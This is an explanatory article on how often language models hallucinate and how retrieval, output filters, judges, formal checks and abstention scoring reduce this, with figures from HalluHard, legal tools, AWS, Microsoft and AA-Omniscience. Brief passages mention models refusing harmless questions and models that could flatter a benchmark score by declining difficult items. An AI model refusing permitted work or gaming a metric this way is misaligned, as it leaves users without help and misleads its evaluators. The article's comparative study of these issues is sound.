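|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the configurations tested. Outside coding, where the rate counts whole answers instead of claims, search lowered Claude's rate from about 71% of claims to 31%, and GPT-5.2's from 61% to 46%.

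Search made a large difference in research and medicine but a much smaller one in law, where GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it. In coding, search halved GPT-5.2's errors. Claude's rose slightly, but with 600 answers per configuration, that rise could easily be chance.

Users read whole answers, so the failure rate per claim understates how often they will encounter a problem. If 31% of claims fail and the failures are independent, only about 16% of answers with five claims will have no failed claims (0.69⁵). Freeman and colleagues use the same formula for lists of equipment data, but warn that one early mistake often causes several later ones. If errors cluster this way, more answers would have no errors, and others would have many.

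### A source that exists and a source that supports the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported separately how often each of the judge's two checks failed.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

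With search, GPT-5.2 and Claude both cited real sources more than 90% of the time. But the sources failed to support about half of GPT-5.2's claims and three in ten of Claude's. A product that checks only whether its links work would miss most of these unsupported claims.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models do better on titles than on contents because a paper's title appears in many places on the web, while its finer details may appear only in the full text. Search should help, but the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model can find the right paper and still have to guess what is in it.

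This may also explain part of the gap between the two models. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often. An encyclopedia page is easier to open and report correctly, though a specialist might prefer a reference to the original paper. Developers can remove this obstacle by converting PDFs to text before indexing them.

A true claim can fail because the model cited the wrong paper for it, so the failure rates do not show how many claims were false. The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers and agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. The judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. It was therefore wrong on about one claim in eight, which is large relative to a hallucination rate of 30%, so small differences between models are weak evidence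 that one hallucinates less than another. The drop from 84% to 30% in research is far too big for the judge's errors to explain.

HalluHard's questions were deliberately hard. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1% accuracy. That is close to the maximum, since about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong. Retrieval nearly solves the problem when a page states the answer and the user wants only that fact. Most questions about a refund deadline are like this, but a request to compare three warranties in detail is more like the questions in HalluHard.

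### Errors that carry over

In the three subjects with citations, hallucinations became more common as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. The model receives the whole conversation each time, so the prompt contains its earlier mistakes as well as the documents. If the shop's chatbot invents free collection in its first answer, the chatbot may treat the offer as real when the shopper asks about a pick-up date. A developer can have the software search the documents again for every question, but the invented statement stays in the prompt unless the software removes it. In coding, hallucinations became less common as conversations went on, apparently because users move from building a whole program to fixing one function.

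More reasoning did not always reduce hallucinations. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium, and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was about 45% at all three of its settings. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims and references, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

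These models are now about a year old. Current ones probably have lower rates, since larger and newer models generally did better within a family (without search, GPT-5 averaged 71.8% and GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8%). That is an extrapolation, and it gives little indication of how many of the remaining errors are content failures.

### Legal research tools that promised reliable citations

Lawyers were among the first customers for commercial products built on retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters claimed that its method avoided hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025). They put about 200 legal questions to three tools from the two companies and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source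 that did not support it.

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI on roughly 17% each. Retrieval therefore helped, but much less than the advertising suggested. Lexis+ AI performed better than Ask Practical Law AI despite their similar hallucination rates. It answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

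In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case is real and many documents discuss the test, so a similarity search will readily find it, but the search may rank the judgment that overruled it lower. LexisNexis's promise could be true if it meant only that the links lead to real documents, though most lawyers would expect more from the phrase.

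Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) later ran a randomised trial in which law students completed legal tasks with a retrieval-based tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained roughly as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. This is a better result for retrieval, but the students could correct the tool's output before handing it in, so the trial measured the tool and its user together. On HalluHard's legal questions, most of which come from Magesh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 with search failed on 33% of claims. That rate isn't comparable with the 2024 rates, which were per answer, but newer models don't seem to have solved the problem.

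### Whether grounding solves the problem

Retrieval should reduce hallucinations, since a model given a person's birthday in its prompt no longer has to guess it. This works when the documents contain the answer and the search finds it. Otherwise, the model still lacks the answer and tends to give one anyway. Retrieval does not by itself train the model to recognize that an answer is missing, and Roig found that models good at finding facts in documents may still invent missing ones.

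Even a complete document doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a Google paper, reports scores of 62% to 74% for staying faithful to a supplied document. The three models whose scores it lists individually (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) all did better on questions they answered with web search, but the questions were different, so this doesn't show that searching is safer than supplying a document.

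Newer models are considerably less likely to invent an answer that a document doesn't contain, at least in a simple case. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions about a metric missing from the target document. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing an answer 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, which makes its score hard to compare with the others. High scores are evidently achievable, but a developer can't assume that every recent model will reach them.

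A chatbot that declines too often can also score well on questions that its documents don't answer. Vectara, which ranks models by how often their summaries depart from a supplied article, calculates this rate only on the articles a model summarises. A model could therefore improve its rate by refusing the difficult ones, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles summarised. A client testing a shop chatbot needs both figures too, measured on questions that the documents answer and questions that they don't.

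The test questions that the documents can't answer should be about real products. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions without supplying documents, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models guessed more often, and declined less often, when the work was real than when it was wholly invented. A test that uses imaginary sofas would therefore probably make a chatbot look safer than it is, since shoppers mostly ask about sofas that the shop sells, and about details that nobody wrote down. The client can fill some of these gaps. For example, if the returns policy states that the shop quotes collection fees by phone, the software can retrieve an answer to the question about the mattress.

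## Filters that check the output

An output filter checks the finished answer and can catch some of the hallucinations that remain even when the model has the right documents. It also flags some correct answers, and in a product whose answers are mostly right, these false alarms can outnumber the hallucinations it catches.

Content moderation also checks finished answers, but it blocks harmful text rather than false text. Nvidia's toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, has separate filters for each. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a moderation filter that uses a model to check whether an answer is legal, ethical and harmless. An invented refund rule would probably pass this check. To catch it, the toolkit offers a fact-checking filter for products that supply the model with documents and a hallucination filter for products that don't.

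### Fixed rules and lookups

The simplest filters use ordinary code. Software in a furniture shop's chatbot can search each answer for product names and prices, look them up in the shop's database, and flag any that are missing or different. A coding tool can check that a package exists in the public registry before suggesting it, and a legal tool can look up each case in a court database. These checks are fast, use little computing power, and always give the same result for the same input.

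A lookup covers only what someone has put on the list. It would catch an invented sofa, but not a false claim that a real sofa is waterproof. Names with several meanings also cause trouble. The résumé filter in *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) searches for 257 cloud computing services. One of them, Amazon's "Lambda", is also a keyword in the programming language Python. The filter therefore counts a match only if it finds the provider's name, such as "AWS", or two of its services. This prevents some false alarms, but the filter can miss a single invented mention of an Amazon service.

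### Comparing each sentence with the documents

A filter can also compare an answer with the documents the model received. It splits the answer into claims, and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into fixed categories) decides whether each claim follows from the documents, contradicts them, or does neither. Suppose the documents give shoppers 100 nights to return a mattress but don't mention collection. "You have 100 nights" follows from them, and "You have 30 nights" contradicts them. "Collection is free" does neither, so a filter that flags only contradictions would miss it.

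Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a commercial filter of this type. Microsoft fine-tuned a language model for the task because, it says, asking a general model whether an answer was grounded missed too many unsupported claims. The filter has a fast mode that returns only a yes or no, and a slower one that explains each flag. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live products and the slower one for finding faults during development. Developers can also set the filter for medical or general text, and for summaries or answers to questions. Microsoft supports only English, but the service accepts text in other languages, so a developer could run it on French answers without getting an error.

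Length limits can cause a similar problem. J C (2025) reported on Microsoft's support forum, in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, that a preview version flagged a test text of 750 characters but not one of 751, although the documented limit was 7,500. Microsoft may have fixed this since. A developer can find such faults by testing a filter with long answers that contain known errors.

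Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a filter in Bedrock, its service for renting out models. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the filter gives each answer one score for grounding in the source and another for relevance to the question. The developer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and the filter can block any answer that scores lower.

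In one of Amazon's examples, a bank's documents give 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, and the model answers "23.99%". A lookup would find that number in the documents and pass the answer. The grounding check should flag it because the number is for a different charge.

The filter has two versions. The older one, Classic, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. If the shop's chatbot correctly worked out when a customer's 100 nights end, Classic could flag the answer. The newer version, Standard, allows for reasoning and conversation, and AWS suggests a threshold of 0.7 as a starting point for such uses. Classic is the default, and a developer who updates a Standard filter without naming the version switches it back to Classic. The two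 versions can score the same answer differently, so AWS advises testing the thresholds again after switching versions. In both versions, the source can have up to 100,000 characters, the question 1,000 and the answer 5,000.

### Asking the same question again

Some products have no documents to compare an answer with. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, instead compared the model's answers with one another. If a model has learned a fact, repeated answers should agree, whereas guesses are likely to differ. One version of their method works as follows:

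1. The model writes the main answer at a temperature of 0.
2. It answers the same question 20 more times at a temperature of 1.
3. For each sentence of the main answer, a checking model reads each of the 20 samples and decides whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and any other output as 0.5.
4. The average of these 20 numbers is the sentence's hallucination score.

If the main answer gives a birthday and only one of the 20 samples gives the same date, the sentence scores 0.95. The developer flags sentences that score above a chosen threshold.

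Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, in which human annotators had labelled 1,908 sentences for accuracy. On a measure of how well a method ranks false sentences above true ones, random guessing would score 73 out of 100, GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83, and SelfCheckGPT scored considerably higher. But 73% of the sentences contained errors, so the test gives little idea of how many false alarms SelfCheckGPT would raise in a product that is usually right.

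The method also takes a lot of computation, because checking an average passage of eight sentences requires 20 extra answers and 160 verdicts. NeMo's hallucination filter takes less because it puts all but one of its sampled answers into a single prompt and asks a model whether the remaining answer agrees with them.

The samples need a high temperature because, at zero, the model would write nearly the same answer every time, and the filter would find agreement even on a guess. The checking call needs a low temperature so that the checker gives its most probable verdict. Rebedea and colleagues sample at 1 and check at 0, but *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) found that the public version of SelfCheckGPT worked best at a sampling temperature of 0.5.

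Two answers can agree in different words, such as "100 nights" and "a little over three months". Semantic entropy allows for this by sorting the samples into groups with the same meaning. A model puts two answers in one group if each follows from the other. In its simplest version, the filter then calculates

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers all have the same meaning, H is 0. If five give 100 nights, three give 30 and two give 60, H is 1.03. Ten different birthdays give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The filter flags an answer when H is above a chosen value.

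None of these methods can catch an error that the model repeats every time. Suppose most shops in the training text allow 30 days, and the model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.97 when asked about the mattress. All 20 samples then agree on the wrong answer more than half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54), and the average hallucination score is only about 0.03. Freeman and colleagues had a model answer repeatedly until two consecutive answers were similar enough, and they also warn that a stable answer may still be wrong.

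Sampling can also flag true statements. If a biography correctly mentions a woman's school but most of the samples leave it out, the sentence's score rises. Rebedea and colleagues couldn't measure this problem because they tested NeMo's filter on only 20 questions, all with false premises, such as one about the founding of an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico. An older OpenAI model declined none of the questions, and the filter caught 70% of its answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined or hedged on 65% by itself, and adding the filter raised this to 95%.

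### A second model as judge

A judge is a general language model that receives an answer, usually with some evidence, and gives a verdict on it. NeMo's fact-checking filter uses a judge to check whether the documents support the answer. Rebedea and colleagues tested it on an equal mix of supported answers and answers subtly altered so that the documents no longer supported them. Two OpenAI models, both now very old, were each right about 80% of the time. In HalluHard, the 2026 test described earlier, the verdicts of a judge that searched the web matched those of human annotators on 87.9% of claims.

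A judge is easier to adapt than a trained classifier because developers can write instructions for it, such as to ignore greetings or to accept a correctly calculated date. But a judge may make the same errors as the model it checks, especially if they are the same model. Freeman and colleagues used one model to write the answers and to rate their similarity, and acknowledge that this risks "circular approval". They suggest comparing the answers' embeddings instead, which would also need fewer model calls. A judge from another company may make different errors, though many models are trained on much of the same web text.

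### Formal checks against written rules

Some answers, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund, depend on several conditions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a filter that tests such answers with formal logic. Before launch, software extracts rules and variables from a document such as a returns policy, and the developer reviews them. One rule might be that a customer can return a product if it is a mattress and she bought it no more than 100 nights ago.

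Suppose the shopper asks about her mattress after six weeks, and the chatbot tells her she is too late to return it. Several language models separately translate the conversation into values for the variables: the product is a mattress, 42 nights have passed, and she can't return it. If enough of the translations agree, a solver (a program that works out what follows from logical statements) checks the values against the rules. Here it finds a contradiction and reports which rule the answer broke. AWS considers the solver's step mathematically sound but warns that the language models may make errors in the translation.

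The threshold in this filter is the share of models that must agree on a translation. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the verdicts more reliable, because fewer of them rest on wrong translations, but the filter also marks more answers as ambiguous. AWS recommends improving the descriptions of the variables before lowering the threshold. For the mattress rule, the description should state that six weeks means 42 nights.

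The rules need as much care as the translation. The mattress rule specifies when a customer can return a mattress, but not when she can't. If the chatbot correctly refuses a return after 120 nights, the solver can neither prove nor contradict the answer. The developer would have to add a second rule that forbids returns after 100 nights.

A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables record. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows late homework. The filter may find this claim valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. The checks support only US English and add delay, particularly when a policy has many variables. They also need the complete answer, so they don't work with streaming, in which the user sees each word as the model produces it.

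An answer can also be logically correct and still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people often draw conclusions the facts don't support from logically sound statements. For example, if a shopper can return her mattress but not her pillow, "You can return the mattress or the pillow" is true in formal logic, since only one of the two has to be returnable. Most shoppers would take it to mean they could return either one. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model look for such misleading conclusions, because such models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

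### When most flags are false alarms

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises an accuracy of up to 99% for the formal checks. An accuracy figure is hard to use by itself. If 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are hallucinated, a filter that passes every answer is 95% accurate, and one that misses 100 of the 500 but never flags a good answer is 99% accurate. A developer therefore needs to know what share of the hallucinations a filter catches and what share of the good answers it flags.

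Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are hallucinated, and a filter blocks 80% of the hallucinated answers and 10% of the good ones. It then blocks 400 hallucinated answers and 950 good ones, so 70% of the blocked answers are false alarms, even though the filter classifies most answers correctly. The filter still helps, because the share of hallucinations among the answers that reach users falls from 5% to 1.2%.

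A stricter threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more good answers. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described, and the other rows show what a looser and a stricter threshold might do.

| Threshold | Hallucinations caught | Good answers flagged | False alarms among flags | Hallucinations among delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 300 (60%) | 285 (3%) | 49% | 2.1% |
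| Middle | 400 (80%) | 950 (10%) | 70% | 1.2% |
| Strict | 475 (95%) | 2,850 (30%) | 86% | 0.4% |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one blocks 100 more hallucinations and 665 more good answers, or about seven good answers for each hallucination. Moving from middle to strict blocks about 25 good answers for each further hallucination, so the strict setting is worthwhile only if a delivered hallucination does more than 25 times as much harm as a blocked good answer. This might be true of a wrong dose of medicine but probably not of a wrong sofa colour. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* lists customer-facing finance as a case that may need a high threshold, and its demonstration sets the grounding threshold at 0.85 and the relevance threshold at 0.5.

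The share of false alarms also depends on how often the model hallucinates:

false-alarm share = (1 − h) × f / [(1 − h) × f + h × c]

- h is the share of answers that are hallucinated.
- c is the share of hallucinations that the filter catches.
- f is the share of good answers that it flags.

A filter might catch 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 10% of correct answers. If the model hallucinates in 20% of its answers, 33% of the filter's flags will be false alarms. If the model hallucinates in only 1%, 93% will be. A developer who switches to a better model and keeps the same filter will therefore see a larger share of false alarms among the flags, and it may make sense to adjust the threshold so that the filter flags fewer answers.

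A second check on the flagged answers can remove many false alarms. Suppose a judge reviews the 1,350 flagged answers and is right 88% of the time, about the rate for HalluHard's judge. It would confirm 352 of the 400 hallucinations and clear 836 of the 950 good answers. The remaining 114 false alarms would make up 24% of the final flags, and the developer would pay for the judge on only 13.5% of all answers. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since answers the first filter gets wrong may also be harder for the judge.

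### What to do with a flagged answer

The product can block a flagged answer, rewrite the faulty part, generate a new answer, show a warning or pass the case to a person.

| Action | Added delay after the first check | Added cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Almost none | Almost none | A user with a good question gets no answer |
| Rewrite | One model call, plus a new check | Low to moderate | The filter introduces an error of its own |
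| Regenerate | A full answer and a new check for each attempt | Grows with each attempt | A later hallucination passes the filter |
| Warn | Almost none | Almost none | The user ignores the warning |
| Pass to a person | Minutes or hours | Wages | Staff spend most of their time on false alarms |

A product can take different actions for different questions. In examples by Rebedea and colleagues, a chatbot adds a warning when its answers about a person are inconsistent with each other, but replaces an answer about an employment report if the report doesn't support it. The choice of action also depends on how users react to blocked answers.

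Microsoft's filter has a preview feature that can rewrite an answer automatically. In Microsoft's example, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the document gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The filter changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This matches the document's number but omits the date, so a customer who asks in 2026 may be given an old rate as the current one. If the rate had risen to 5%, the filter would have replaced a true answer with a false one. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources up to date. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* describes the benefit as better agreement with the documents, not guaranteed accuracy.

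Amazon's formal checks only report what they find, so the developer has to program what happens next. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends giving the model its original answer, the error and the broken rule, then checking the new version. If the answer depends on something the customer hasn't mentioned, such as when she bought the mattress, the chatbot can ask her. AWS suggests a limit of two to five attempts, after which the product shows either a standard message or the best version with a warning. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes another toolkit, Guardrails AI, which also writes a corrective prompt and checks the new answer.

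Letting a model retry after a filter rejects its answer can weaken the filter. Suppose a model hallucinates every time it answers a question, and the filter catches each hallucination 80% of the time. With one attempt, a hallucination reaches the user 20% of the time. With five independent attempts, at least one gets past the filter 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A retry prompt that explains the error makes this less likely because it can change the answer, but a prompt that only asks for another try may not help. When the model lacks the information to answer a question, blocking the response is safer than retrying.

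Delay also depends on how the product displays its answers. A filter that needs the complete answer prevents streaming, unless the product shows text and removes it later. AWS warns, for example, that a user may see an irrelevant answer before Amazon's relevance check marks it. Checks before and during the answer add delay too. Rebedea and colleagues found that the three model calls NeMo uses to guide a conversation took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a single call.

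Human review is the most expensive filter. If an employee spends two minutes on each of the 1,350 flagged answers, the review takes 45 hours, and nearly 32 of those hours are spent on answers that were right. An employee who sees so many false alarms may also start approving answers without reading them closely.

The developer must also decide what happens when the filter fails. Indukuri and Agrawal's résumé product treats a timeout or an unreadable verdict from the judge as a rejection. By contrast, Amazon warns that some AWS requests succeed without the formal checks, and return no error, if the developer forgets to mark which text to examine. A counter in the response reads zero when this happens, so the product should check that counter every time.

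### The résumé experiments

Indukuri and Agrawal tested several guardrails together in a product that rewrites résumés to suit job advertisements. They used 25 synthetic résumés and five advertisements likely to make a model embellish. Without guardrails, the model replaced Amazon's cloud services with Microsoft's in the description of one role. In another rewrite, it gave a bank analyst experience with vector databases in a job that ended in 2019, years before the technology became common.

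The product had five defences. The prompt contained the release dates of various technologies, along with rules against changing facts. One fixed check restored the original text if a new cloud provider appeared, and another rejected any version that removed more than one bullet point from a job. A separate model judged the result. After three failed attempts, the software merged the best version with the original.

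At a temperature of zero, the three models made between 2.48 and 5.36 detected errors per résumé without defences, and between 0.04 and 0.12 with all five. These figures exaggerate the improvement. Wrong cloud services made up 79–89% of the original errors, and the researchers counted them with the same code that removed them, so the count had to fall to zero. They acknowledge this, and give more weight to technologies that appeared in a job before their release:

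| Model and temperature | Without defences | With all five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, T = 0 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, T = 0.3 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, T = 0.7 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, T = 1 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, T = 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, T = 0 | 19 | 1 |

Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that fixed checks help most with weak models and high temperatures, where models follow the prompt less reliably. The results for weak models fit this, since GPT-4o-mini and Llama made more errors without defences and almost none with them. The results for temperature are less clear. The defences removed six of GPT-4.1-nano's seven anachronisms at temperature 0 but only four of eight at temperature 1. The main defence against anachronisms is the list of release dates in the prompt, so the drop shows a prompt rule becoming less effective. That is a reason to add fixed checks, but it doesn't measure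 how much they help.

With the prompt rules against changing facts as the only defence, the researchers detected no errors, compared with three for the full set of defences. Two of those three were probably false alarms, such as a change from "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst". But the researchers tested the prompt rules alone only on GPT-4.1-nano at a temperature of zero. Testing them at a temperature of 1, or on Llama, would have measured directly what the fixed checks add.

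The résumés could also have contained undetected errors, because the check for invented content compared only company names and job titles. If a model had added that a candidate cut response times by 90%, none of the detectors would have caught it. A lookup wouldn't have caught it either, because only the candidate knows whether it is true.

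## Letting the model say "I don't know"

A filter works on an answer the model has already written, but a developer can prevent some hallucinations earlier by getting the model to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Leading models differ widely in how often they abstain. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will also withhold some answers that would have been right.

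### Abstention, refusal and hedging

Suppose a shopper asks the furniture shop's chatbot for the mattress collection fee, which isn't in its documents. If the chatbot replies that it has no information about the fee, it abstains. If it replies "Collection is probably free, but please check", it hedges by giving an answer and marking it as uncertain. If she asks for another customer's address, the chatbot should refuse because sharing the address would do harm, whether or not it has the address. Abstaining depends instead on whether an answer is likely to be right.

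Companies measure unnecessary refusals separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's GPT-6 models, gives the share of harmless biology questions that each model did not refuse. The share was 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol. These figures don't measure how likely either model is to invent a collection fee.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can also leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. The chatbot could confirm that the shop collects mattresses without naming a price, or ask for a postcode if the fee depends on distance. Either reply may help the shopper more than "I don't know", but both are harder to grade, so most tests sort responses into right, wrong and unanswered.

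### When an answer is worth giving

Ordinary tests reward guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than a missing one. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a probability. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

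p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Expected score at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
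| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | 0.5 |

The first row is ordinary grading, under which any guess is worth making. (For t = 0.75, the 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Several Indian entrance exams have penalised wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the threshold, and that the best-known tests, including tests of programming, should adopt the rule. If the penalty is unstated, either a cautious model or a bold one can come first, depending on the size of the penalty. If the question states the threshold, a single model can do best at every level, provided it becomes more cautious as the level rises. They call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage. Kalai and colleagues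 leave open whether existing models behave this way.

Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a public test because the harm varies with the product and its users. Setting the penalty is easier for the developer of a single product. If a correct answer from a shop's chatbot saves €2 of staff time and a wrong one costs €18 in refunds and complaints, the penalty should be 9 times the reward for a correct answer, and the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

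A model does not need to know much to say "I don't know" when it should. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that knows no Māori can safely decline every question in the language, while a model that knows some Māori has the harder task of working out which questions it can answer.

### Measuring abstention with AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that scores abstention in much this way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The model gets no documents and can't search. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example,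 if the model is asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct.

The test produces three main figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **The net score** is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. A wrong answer therefore costs one point, as in the rule above at t = 0.5.
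- **The hallucination rate** is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The other responses in this group are abstentions and partially correct answers.

A model can lead on accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 update that removed questions that were too easy for the models, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November, 68%. Its net score was 46, so it must have given about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is about 69% of the 32 it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and its sister model Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score.

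| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most 48 | 2 to 4 | At least 48 | At most 46 | 4% |

Some of these numbers are calculated from the published ones, and rounding could move Fable's hallucination rate by about four points either way. Argon's accuracy can't be much above 48%, because its net score would then have passed Fable's and put it in the top three, where it did not appear. Argon makes very few errors, but its limited accuracy means it leaves about half or more of these questions without a full answer.

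The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and the hundredth wrongly would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs to know how often the model's answers are wrong. Of the questions that Fable answered either correctly or wrongly, it got about 24% wrong, compared with about 7% for Carbon.

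The hallucination rate can also make a weak model look good. In the 2025 test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but answered only 16% of questions correctly. It therefore gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than it got right. A year later, on a harder set of questions, Fable gave about as many wrong answers and four times as many correct ones, but its hallucination rate was far higher.

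The best model for a product depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable scores higher than Carbon only if that penalty is less than about half the credit for a correct answer. With a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130, and Argon would score higher than Carbon if its accuracy were above roughly 39%. This calculation assumes that the models would give the same answers under the higher penalty. A behaviourally calibrated model would abstain more often, but the test's instructions, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, don't give a numerical confidence threshold for answering.

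Models have improved quickly on this measure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, reported that all but three models were more likely to be wrong than right. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Anthropic's models also had the three lowest hallucination rates, and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times Claude Haiku's. A year later, Google's models had the two lowest rates. Developers who chose a provider in 2025 for its low hallucination rates have good reason to test again.

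### OpenAI's results in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The newer model gave two fewer correct answers per 100 questions and 49 fewer wrong ones.

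If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model −4. The newer model still answered too readily by this standard, since it was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted.

OpenAI's tests from autumn 2026 are closer to ordinary use. The company collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged factual errors, removed identifying details, and had newer models respond to them. It measured how often the new responses contained any factual error and how often they repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, where the models reason least.

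OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use, because it chose conversations that are prone to hallucination. The choice may also favour new models, because each conversation is in the set only after an earlier model failed on it. A new model that was no more reliable overall, but made different mistakes, would still look better. This affects the count of repeated errors most.

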